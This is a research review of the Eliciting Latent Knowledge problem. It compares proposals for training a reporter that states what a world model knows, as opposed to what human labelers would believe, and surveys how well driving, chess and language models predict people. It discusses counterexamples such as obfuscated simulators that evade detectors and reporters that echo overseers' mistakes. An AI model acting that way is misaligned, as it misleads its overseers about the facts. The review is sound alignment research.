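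A stronger requirement would be that the world model can predict one part of each training input from the rest. That might pin down most of the world model, including how people use language, so that requiring agreement would save almost nothing. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most fatal objection to the original scheme, and suggests checking for agreement on every possible input, not just the training data.

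People don't understand every question, so the repaired check has to skip the ones they wouldn't understand. The obvious way to identify these is to consult the model of people, but then a model of people who understand nothing would pass automatically. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. If it takes 100 bits to specify such people, at least one in $2^{100}$ of the candidates passes, so the agreement condition can't save more than 100 bits, which basically defeats the repaired scheme. One solution might be to check agreement only on basic facts about the world, chosen by a rule that doesn't refer to people. Hubinger doesn't think such a rule would be very difficult to find.

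The scheme could also distort the people in the world model. A network saves bits if it models people as never bringing about situations in which their behavior would be complicated to describe. In Hubinger's example, the modeled people never choose to live for a million years. Such a network would fit the training data but have a false model of its overseers.

One of Hubinger's readers objected that agreement makes sense mainly for closed questions, such as how many chairs are in a room. An open question, such as how to design a chair, has many true answers, and a head that always selects the ones a person would select is close to predicting the person. Christiano replied by softening the condition so that the translating head only has to give answers that the imitating head rates as plausible.

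Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) describes a different gap in the two-headed scheme. The scheme offsets the length of the translator by saving bits on a model of people that the predictor needed anyway. But imitation can be shorter than translation even when the predictor had no other use for such a model. Suppose people think in terms of solid objects and the predictor thinks in terms of small parts. A translator needs a map from arrangements of parts to objects. A simulator can instead take the video footage that the predictor expects and infer which objects would most likely have produced it. This requires the people's own model of the world but no map, and like any simulator, it fails when the footage is false.

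The simulator can save bits here too, because people's model of the world and the predictor's model have to agree about everyday observations. People presumably arrived at their model by looking for simple explanations of what they see, so a simplicity prior is a good guide to it. Christiano saw no reason why a randomly chosen map should do as well, but he was not very confident in the argument. If the argument is right, the two-headed scheme removes the advantage of simulators that use the model of people already in the predictor, but not the advantage of those that include their own.

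### Penalizing knowledge of people

Another approach is to look for a model of people inside the reporter. A simulator reproduces a labeler's reasoning, so its internal state should help to predict labelers, and training could penalize it for that. The Alignment Research Center describes several ways to measure this. Developers could test how well an auxiliary model predicts people's behavior from the reporter's activations, measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well, or compare its structure with that of a known predictor of people. Since a translator's answers usually match a labeler's, the test has to cover something other than correct answers, such as what people say when they are unsure.

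Calvin McCarter's entry, which earned an honorable mention, aimed for what McCarter called mind-blindness. McCarter would train a separate human simulator to answer questions about what a person believes, and then a detector to predict this simulator's activations from the reporter's. Training would penalize the reporter whenever the detector succeeded. McCarter reasoned that a human simulation could easily be hidden in a reporter's answers, and perhaps even in its weights, but would be harder to run on real inputs without leaving traces in the activations.

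The center's counterexample to all such proposals is an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers through a computation too scrambled to be useful for anything else. An extreme version could use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works while preserving what it computes, but much simpler scrambling would defeat the measures above. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so having one wouldn't help anyone recognize it.

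Scrambling takes extra bits, so the penalty does make the simulator longer. In Christiano's figures, the simulator is still shorter than the translator if the scrambling takes fewer than 9,000 bits. With a physics-only predictor, a translator of the same length was already shorter than the simulator, and the penalty would only widen the gap. The center's argument also shows only that a short obfuscated simulator could exist. Whether gradient descent would find one is an empirical question.

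Choosing how powerful to make the detector is also hard. A comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* discusses an adversarial detector that tries to extract facts about people from a model's internal states. If the detector trains for long enough, it may learn those facts itself, and then its success does not show that the model had them. Limiting the detector's training or computing power avoids this problem but makes the detector easier to evade.

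### Penalizing dependence on late-computed variables

A predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show, and it produces the finished video last. A translator can read the diamond's position as soon as the predictor has computed it, while a simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

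Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has reached the theft. A simulator can't answer until the predictor has reached the rip, because before then it can't determine what someone who watches the whole video will conclude.

The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first hacks the camera to always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to notice. After the hack, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it's still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be there or that viewers will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training episodes without causing errors, the penalty favors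 it. The reporter then wrongly answers "yes" when the thief does take the diamond.

The shortcut works only if the reporter has early access to what viewers will notice. A predictor that represents viewers' beliefs as events unfold would make this information easy to get. If the predictor represents only objects, the reporter would have to use extra computation to infer the viewers' conclusions itself. So the penalty seems more promising for a world model that contains no model of its overseers.

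Several contest entries sought a similar effect by limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter can read. The Alignment Research Center points out that the old problem returns if the reporter can choose different activations for each input, because determining what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Giving the reporter a fixed set for each question prevents this. But a predictor might store its conclusions as a list, in whatever order it reached them, so no fixed place would hold the answer. Other entries would give each of many reporters a random set of activations, in the hope that some sets allow translation but not imitation. This fails if imitation needs so few activations that nearly every set large enough for translation also allows imitation.

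### Changing or compressing what the reporter reads

A translator is specific to one predictor and produces nonsense when attached to another that uses its variables differently. A simulator that reads only the video works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Scherlis notes that this resembles the two-headed scheme. Both methods favor reporters that give sensible results with only a small share of the possible world models.

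A simulator can escape the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects and giving nonsense answers with any other. This description would be very long for a messy predictor but short for a low-level physics simulation, because its variables, however numerous, all obey the same few laws. Two contest entries went further and penalized reporters that would be easy to adapt to other predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that an obfuscated simulator would also pass this test.

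The penalty also assumes that the simulator has its own model of people. A simulator that instead points to the predictor's model of people depends on where the predictor represents them. A change to the predictor therefore breaks it as easily as it breaks a translator, and the penalty gives the translator no advantage. The two-headed scheme has the opposite limitation, since it targets simulators that use such a pointer and may not help against others.

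Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed removing the information that a simulator needs, as did an entrant listed only as "P". In one version, a compressor network reduces the predictor's state to a summary that is enough to answer many questions. Another network is trained to reconstruct the observations from the summary, and training penalizes the compressor when the reconstruction succeeds. A reporter that sees only the summary can't easily predict what someone watching the video would think.

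The compressor still has access to the predictor's full state, so it could imitate the labelers itself by predicting what a labeler would believe about the questions and encoding only that. The summary would be shorter than one that allows translation, because it would leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. It would also reproduce the labelers' mistakes. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether this kind of imitation is computationally feasible, since the simplest version has to enumerate every possible world. In practice, the center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate in others. If the predictor contained a model of its overseers, imitation would presumably be easier, because the compressor could copy beliefs that the predictor had already worked out.

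### Does anybody have to find the overseer model?

To penalize late variables, reporters that work with many predictors, or summaries that reveal the video, developers have to know where the predictor represents its inputs and outputs, but not where it represents people. Mind-blindness requires more, because McCarter's detector has to recognize a simulation of a person by its resemblance to another such simulation.

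The two-headed scheme is the most demanding. Its first stage has to leave a gap in the world model exactly where the model of people will go, and specifying that gap takes bits that Christiano's sum leaves out. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, although a network that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size, might help. Scherlis also reports confusion about how to divide the parameters. Even a clearly separated model of people could be hard to translate. In Hubinger's example, the world model predicts people by reasoning about their neurons, and a translator couldn't easily work out from that what words mean.

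A developer could instead supply the model of the overseer. In *ELK Proposal: Thinking Via A Human Imitator*, the predictor has to do part of its thinking inside a frozen simulation of the labeler. An encoder writes the predictor's current state into the simulated labeler's mind, the labeler thinks for a while, and a decoder passes the result back to the predictor. The hope is that the labeler contributes more useful thinking when the encoder describes the situation accurately. To answer a question, the encoder writes in the predictor's final state and a reporter reads off what the simulated labeler believes. The timing of the handoffs varies randomly during training so that the encoder can't easily treat questions differently from ordinary thinking.

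Hubinger's counterexample to this is an encoder that shows the labeler footage from imaginary extra cameras. During training, the footage is accurate and helps the labeler think. But a trick that would fool those cameras if they existed also fools the labeler. The proposal's author thinks there is about a 90% chance that every simple version has a counterexample. The analysis also assumes a perfect simulation of the labeler, which nobody has.

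A more recent theorem by Friedl and colleagues, about evaluators who make no mistakes in training, covers only methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents. The penalties above are meant to avoid that indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It also assumes that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the long translations that make imitation attractive.

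Friedl and colleagues also explain why existing ways to reward honesty don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands over the object. A reporter, however, has to stay honest in use, when nobody is scoring its answers.

The other theorem is harder to get around because learnable mistakes in training make imitation optimal. A penalty on imitation can then produce an honest agent only if the penalty is larger than the score the agent loses by contradicting its evaluator.

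## Prediction tests: people in driving, robotics and game-playing models

How easily a reporter can imitate its labelers depends partly on how much the world model already represents about people. One way to find out is to test whether the model can predict what people do. A model that does this reliably must represent whatever the predictions require, but a model that fails may still represent more than its output shows.

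Models trained mainly on sensor data predict fairly well how people move, and some of them predict a little of what people want and believe. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can predict how a viewer would judge a scene, which a human simulator needs to do.

### Driving

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model from the self-driving company Wayve that generates matching video for several cameras around a car. Its inputs include the car's motion, the road layout and the configuration of other road users. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, which had already learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can place other road users in the scene and set how they behave.

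When an engineer sets a pedestrian's behavior, the model only has to render it. Changing what the car does is a harder test, because the model must then predict how everyone nearby would react. Waymo uses its model this way to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on, but the company gives no figures for how often its simulated people do what real people did. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the usual measures of image quality don't capture the kind of correctness that matters for driving, and the field lacks standard tests of how simulated traffic responds to interventions.

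Better figures are available for the narrower task of predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road. The systems used are specialized classifiers, not world models, but their results give some idea of how much a short clip reveals. In the standard test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, a system receives about half a second of footage of a pedestrian and predicts whether they will cross one to two seconds later. The two main datasets are JAAD, with 346 clips, and PIE, which has almost ten times as many frames. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes two versions of JAAD. JAAD-beh consists mostly of people who are crossing or about to cross, and JAAD-all adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing.

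The table gives results from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026). The third column is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the system's accuracy, precision and recall.

| Test set | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-beh | 74% | About 70% | 0.70 |
| JAAD-all | 91% | About 82% | 0.85 |
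| PIE | 92% | About 77% | 0.90 |

*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports similar accuracies of 74%, 93% and 90% for a different system. It's fairly easy to predict that someone far from the road won't cross it. Among people already at the curb, the predictions are only slightly better than assuming everybody crosses. So most of the accuracy probably comes from where people are and how they are moving, and little of it from inferring what they are about to decide.

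Driving systems also do much worse when people behave unusually. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, built 88 realistic scenarios using data on dangerous encounters from real traffic videos. The mean driving score of seven leading models fell from 88.8 to 47.4. This doesn't isolate the models' knowledge of people, because a low score can come from a bad prediction, a bad reaction to a good prediction, or a situation with no good option. But when a pedestrian misjudges a gap in traffic, their movements are hard to predict without some idea of what they have noticed.

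### Video models, goals and false beliefs

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video, much of which presumably shows people. Its developers then trained an action-conditioned version for robots on less than 62 hours of robot video. In the developers' own tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on recognizing motions and 39.7% on anticipating what somebody in a kitchen will do next. The second score is recall-at-5, which counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the model's five best guesses. Knowing what a cook is trying to make helps to predict the cook's next action, but a model would also do fairly well by learning common habits, such as closing a fridge after opening it.

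*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests goals and beliefs more directly. It gave 11 video generators a still image and a sentence describing what the person in it perceives, believes or wants, without naming any action. For example, if a man believes an object is in a box when it's somewhere else, a correct video shows him opening the empty box. Each of the 372 images has two prompts that differ only in the mental state. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time about whether the person took the correct action.

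The best generator, Google's Veo 3.1, showed the right action for 59.5% of prompts, and the worst, LTX 2.3, for 11.9%. Scores for visual quality were much closer together, between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. Veo did about equally well on perception, belief and desire. On paired prompts, it got both right 54.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for LTX. (The pair figures seem to cover only some of the prompts, because two other generators score higher on pairs than they do overall.)

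In one common failure, which Li and colleagues call "Omniscient Bias", the generator shows the person acting on the true state of the world, so the man goes straight to where the object really is. Other failed videos show neither of the two relevant actions, which may only mean that the generator had trouble producing the movement. The prompt states the person's belief outright, which makes the test easier than working from ordinary footage, where a model has to infer the belief.

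Omniscient Bias would sometimes make a reporter answer correctly even if it reported a human's beliefs instead of the facts. Suppose a thief steals the diamond in the SmartVault while the guard is asleep, and the world model represents the guard as knowing about the theft. A reporter that relies on the guard's belief would then correctly answer that the diamond is gone. This protection would disappear as the model got better at representing false beliefs, so developers shouldn't count on it.

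| System | What it learned from | Evidence | Knowledge about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 and Waymo's world model | Driving footage, plus general video for Waymo's | Realistic simulated traffic | How they move |
| Crossing predictors | Labeled street footage | 74–93% accuracy | How they move, and perhaps their immediate intentions |
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet and robot video | 39.7% recall-at-5 on the next kitchen action | How they move, and some of their goals |
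| Video generators such as Veo 3.1 | Mostly video and captions | 12–60% of actions correct | What they want and believe, unreliably |

### The pedestrian and the labeler

None of this is a model of a labeler. A driving model learns about pedestrians because they affect the footage. If someone steps off the curb, the next frames change, and a model that predicted the step makes a smaller error. A labeler who watches the recording a week later doesn't affect the frames, so a model trained only to predict footage gains nothing by representing that labeler.

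The pedestrian and the labeler also have different information. A pedestrian behind a parked van can't see the car, and a good driving model might represent that. The labeler can replay what the car's cameras recorded but has no other information about the scene. As with the thief in the SmartVault, a reporter could perhaps reuse the model's representation of who can see what, but it would have to learn to apply that to somebody watching the recording.

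Labels can put the viewer's judgment into the training data. Footage shows whether a pedestrian crossed but not whether they meant to, so unless somebody asks the pedestrian, a label for intention is a viewer's opinion. The PIE dataset labels the intention to cross separately from the crossing itself, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes in a survey of such datasets. A model trained on those intention labels learns how viewers judge pedestrians, which makes it an overseer model for one narrow question.

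A language-model backbone makes a much bigger difference. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) tested a system based on Google's Gemini, a language model that also accepts video, on short clips from JAAD-beh without training it on the task. It was 73% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.76, which is about as good as the specialized systems, although the tests differ in some details. Gemini had apparently learned as much about pedestrians from its general training as the specialized systems learned from the dataset.

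That training also covers far more than pedestrians, because people write about what they saw, what they concluded from it and how they turned out to be wrong. A world model built on such a backbone, like the robot model that Berg and colleagues made from a vision-language model, probably starts with some knowledge of how people judge scenes, even if its robot data contains no people. (The next section covers how well language models predict such judgments.) Merely accepting text prompts is weaker evidence of such knowledge, because a driving simulator can learn what "a rainy evening" looks like without learning what a viewer would think of it.

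### Chess with and without human games

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train similar networks with or without human data and measure how often they choose the move that a person played. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) calls this move-matching accuracy. A chess move also shows which move the player judged to be best. A network that predicts human moves, including mistakes, therefore resembles a human simulator, while one that finds the best move is closer to a direct translator. Both choose the same move when the player's judgment is correct.

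*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing against itself, without human games, and chooses each move by searching ahead. Its network learns to predict how much of the search each move will receive and who will win. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested several versions of Leela on games from the website Lichess. They used about 500,000 positions for each of nine skill levels, leaving out openings and moves made in time trouble. The best version matched 46% of human moves. Stockfish, an engine that uses a different kind of search and rules written by experts, matched between 33% and 41%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained networks like Leela's, called Maia, on 12 million human games per skill level. Maia matched up to 52.9% of human moves.

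The engines can match about 40% of human moves without any model of people, because many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, that both engines and people find. One version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900 (higher is stronger). Each version of Maia did best near the skill level it had trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, which are the cases where a human simulator and a direct translator differ.

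Leela has become much stronger since 2020, but not noticeably better at predicting people. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) compared a recent Leela network, used without search, with several models of human play on two sets of Lichess games. The results are as follows.

| Model | Main training data | Blitz games | Rapid games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Self-play | 41.3% | 40.8% |
| Maia | Human games | 50.4% | 50.9% |
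| Maia-2 | Human games | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| UniMaia | Human games, on top of Leela | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Allie | Human games | 56.4% | 56.0% |

Maia-3 is the best current predictor of human chess moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicts the player's move 57.1% of the time on a test set of 884,049 blitz positions. No predictor could get close to 100%, because players of equal skill often choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues also trained the same architecture on self-play games from the chess engine Leela, and the resulting model made Leela stronger. The training data therefore seems to explain most of the difference between an engine and a predictor of people.

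GPT-3.5's score is striking because nobody designed it to play chess. Its training text presumably included many records of human games, and to predict that text it had to predict the players. Christiano had this kind of case in mind, where a model learns to predict people because its main task requires it.

### The cost of adding a human model

UniMaia shows roughly how much data it takes to add a human model to a network that has none. Siu and Istead left Leela's network unchanged and trained an add-on that adjusts its computation at every layer, based on a text description of the players. After training on about 67 million human moves, the combined model matched 55% of moves, up from 41%. Maia-2 trained on 9.15 billion positions, more than a hundred times as many, and did slightly worse. This is probably because Leela's network already represents threats, pins and other facts that human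 players also think about, so the add-on could reuse these and learn only how people respond to them.

The comparison makes the add-on look somewhat better than it is. The add-on includes a 3-billion-parameter language model that had already trained on chess text, although that model matched only 43% of moves by itself. Training also took a month on two graphics cards, longer than Maia-2 needed. Still, the result suggests that a human model is easier to learn when the world model already knows the subject well. In the earlier worked example's terms, $r$ isn't zero for Leela, even though it has never trained on a human game.

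Even after this reduction, 67 million moves is far more data than the few hundred labels used for the robot-grasping probe. A cruder human model might need fewer moves, but a few hundred would probably not be enough.

Once a model of people in general exists, adapting it to one person takes little data. According to *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), retraining a whole Maia network for one player took at least 5,000 of that player's games, and 1,000 were too few to help. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from Maia-2 and from players with similar styles, and needs about 20 games. Carlson describes each player with 32 numbers (512 bits at 16 bits each). For new players, this starts to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. The improvement is only around 1% in prediction loss for club players, so most of what can be predicted about a player comes from the general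 model.

This pattern matches the theoretical difference between building a human model and pointing to one. A model needs a lot of data to learn how people in general would judge something, but very little more to learn how one person would differ. If labelers resemble chess players in this respect, a world model that already predicts people's judgments could adapt to a team of labelers after a few dozen examples from each.

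Knowing the best move helps little in predicting what most players will do. Carlson added a chess engine's analysis to Maia-3's predictions. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, who are already very strong, the prediction loss fell by only about half a percent. Above 3000 it fell by 22%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. The same experiment in Go improved predictions for professionals but made essentially no difference for amateurs. The strongest players often choose the move a deep search would find, so a model of the game helps to predict them, while predicting other players requires knowing what mistakes they make.

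### A human simulator that still contains the facts

The chess network Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and imitates play at that level. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still keeps track of the board when imitating weak players. They used positions where the network blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate, and the rating made almost no difference.

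They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only its final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only states from the highest rating, the share at the lowest was still 80.0%. So a linear layer can read either the weak player's blunder or the correct move from the same internal state.

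This is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator, because the model kept the facts even though it could imitate mistaken people. But the original layer predicts human moves in every kind of position, whereas Jiao and colleagues trained a separate replacement for each of 71 concepts. On positions that involved other concepts, the replacements were on average worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings. This fits the earlier point that a translator may need examples of each concept.

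The retraining also depended on knowing the best moves in positions where weak players go wrong. A chess engine can supply those moves, but labelers fooled by a false camera feed can't supply the equivalent correct answers.

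## Prediction tests: how well language models predict human judgments

People write a lot about their judgments and mistakes, so a language model is more likely than a driving or chess model to contain an overseer model. Researchers usually test for one by having the language model predict real people's answers. Current models predict typical judgments fairly well but are much worse at predicting the mistakes that distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

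### Survey answers and choices in experiments

Opinion surveys are some way from a labeler's task, because most of their questions have no correct answer, but they offer large samples of real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, then gave them surveys and experiments. A language model received information about each person and answered as that person would. The team later reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, with these results on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

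| How the answer was predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 did little better than giving everybody the most common answer. With everything else, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between that level and how consistently people answered the same questions themselves. Part of this gain is reading comprehension, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but the team designed the study and did the first analyses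 before that.

Language models also predict differences between groups fairly well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of these differences correctly 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used only demographics. Smaller models may have little of this ability. *SimBench* (2025) compared predicted and real distributions of answers across 20 datasets, and ten of the models it tested did worse than guessing that every answer was equally common.

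The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Even with all the information about each person, the simulations by Park and colleagues overstated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked the five effects well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a similar problem with simulations of individual people. For that paper, 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, forecast the results of five experiments. The effects among real participants fell within the 95% confidence interval of these forecasts in all five experiments, but the effects among simulated participants fell outside it in three.

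*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict changes in people's views after they see new material, a task closer to labeling. It compared six models with 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics. Given a participant's initial view, five of the six models predicted the later view without systematic bias in direction, though the size of their errors varied a lot. When the models had to infer the initial view from demographics and personality, all six failed. A model that predicts a labeler's reaction to footage may likewise need information about what the labeler believed beforehand.

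Another approach is to train a model on human choices directly. *Centaur* (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from psychology experiments, and the resulting model predicted behavior better than established cognitive models in every comparison in the paper. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) puts the training data at over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and objects that the result models behavior but not cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also doubts that matching people's behavior is evidence that a model thinks as they do.

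This criticism matters less for a human simulator than for psychology, because the simulator only has to give the same answers as people. But a model that reaches those answers by a different route may stop matching people in unfamiliar situations. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. Like people, the average model was far more likely to choose the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade. According to the theory they tested, people do this because such framing makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes. The models shared people's overall tendency, apparently for different reasons, so their agreement with people on ordinary choices is weak evidence about how they would handle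 a trick that nobody has written about.

### Ratings of AI outputs

Labeling is more like the work of raters who compare or score AI outputs. Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead, partly because of a claim that good model judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) traces this claim to a 2023 test of GPT-4. Much of the evidence for the claim rests on an unequal comparison.

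In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for instance, a judge picked whichever of two arguments most people preferred 72.0% of the time, while any two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular argument. Two people then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which equals 0.56 when $p$ is about 0.67. A judge that always chose the popular argument would match a random individual 67% of the time and the majority every time. It would seem better than people at agreeing with people, when all it had done was leave out individual variation. The real judge missed the majority's choice in 28% of pairs. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing a judge with a majority vote. Correlations can mislead too. In *EuroExec* (2026), a judge's scores correlated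 better with raters' scores than the raters' did with each other, which its researchers attribute to the judge exaggerating the gap between the best and worst systems.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models fairly with people by holding out each human rater in turn and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the others. It used three sets of software ratings and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored below the held-out person on all nine overall measures. On ratings of how well a summary covered Java code, the person scored 0.84 and the models 0.49 to 0.59. On ratings of how well a programmer's note explained the reason for a change, the person scored 0.78 and the models 0.60 to 0.64. Even on code summaries that all three raters had scored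 identically for coverage, the models reached only 0.52 to 0.68.

Choosing items because certain raters disagree about them guarantees that those raters will do badly, so anyone else looks good. Judges seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, and an older model, GPT-4-turbo, led by 0.43 on disputed code summaries. When He, Shan and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the remaining raters' disagreement to determine which summaries counted as disputed, that person also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

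Other recent tests avoid the problem with majority votes by comparing judges with individual raters. *MKA* (2026) covers pass/fail criteria for professional tasks, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether an AI response breaks a given rule, and *GDPval* (2025) covers the relative quality of several pieces of professional work.

| Test | Judge agrees with a rater | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |
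| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *GDPval* | 66% | 71% |

In a smaller test with 69 examples and three experts, *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) reports no gap. On most tasks, a judge comes within a few percentage points of an ordinary rater, but the gap is much larger for the software ratings.

High agreement doesn't by itself show that a model knows anything about raters. A judge's prompt usually asks which answer is better, not which one a rater would choose. If a criterion is easy to check, the judge and the rater agree because both are right. Chess engines similarly match about 40% of human moves without a model of people. The 96% in *MKA* could come from a judge that is closer to a direct translator than to a human simulator. Agreement on matters of taste is better evidence that a model knows about raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses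 containing advertising. A majority vote of eight prompted judges matched only about half of the human labels (first, second or tie), and a small model trained on human preferences did somewhat better than that vote.

### Models trained to predict users' ratings

Some developers now build an overseer model on purpose. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open Gemma 3 models to simulate users, using about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before writing the user's next message, each simulator writes a private evaluation of the chatbot's last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the training ratings from the conversations because the original users hadn't supplied any.

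On new conversations, the simulators' ratings correlated with the inferred ratings at 0.39 to 0.45, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for prompted Gemma models of the same sizes. A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.49, but it was compared with ratings it had inferred itself. Naous and colleagues report that their simulators also beat prompted models of the same size on conversations that users had rated themselves. They then used the simulators' ratings as the reward for training chatbots, which worked about as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computation.

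The evaluations were supposed to reflect only what a user could realistically notice, so a simulator trained on them learns to overlook what users overlook, as a human simulator does.

Explicit ratings may not be necessary. Naous and colleagues also trained versions that only wrote the user's next message, and measured how well each version predicted complaints using the F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most of the real complaints and raises few false alarms. The versions without ratings scored 72 to 74 out of 100, and those with ratings 69 to 73. Predicting chat logs was enough to learn when users would object, and a language model whose general training data includes such logs could learn the same thing without anyone intending it.

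### Particular raters

Predicting one rater is harder than predicting the average. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose one or "neutral". Four fairly old models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to predict these judgments. Without information about the annotator, they were right 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. With one to eight of the annotator's earlier judgments, average accuracy rose to 48.0% and 51.0%. The best setup for both tasks also included transcripts of annotators explaining their decisions aloud, and it reached 58.1% and 55.8%.

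Part of the improvement was specific to the annotator, because examples from a different annotator helped less. But on average, the predictions weren't reliably better than always giving the annotator's most frequent answer. On the 20–23% of items where an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the models predicted that person's answer about 36% of the time. He, Qi and colleagues point out that always predicting the consensus would score zero on these items. But 36% is only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers.

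Annotators' most stable trait was how often they chose "neutral", which had a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks among the ten people who did both. A reporter could learn such a habit from a few labels without modeling any of the annotator's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues expected this kind of arbitrary regularity to favor simulators over translators.

Other tests also suggest that models default to predicting a generic person. When Park and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only demographics, its answers matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and those of the actual person 61% of the time. When they added the interview and survey answers, it matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. With less information, models can predict worse than simple statistics. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human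 Behavior Simulations* (2026), an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters predicted a user's next "like" with 53.6% accuracy, while a guess based on that user's past rate was 59.0% accurate.

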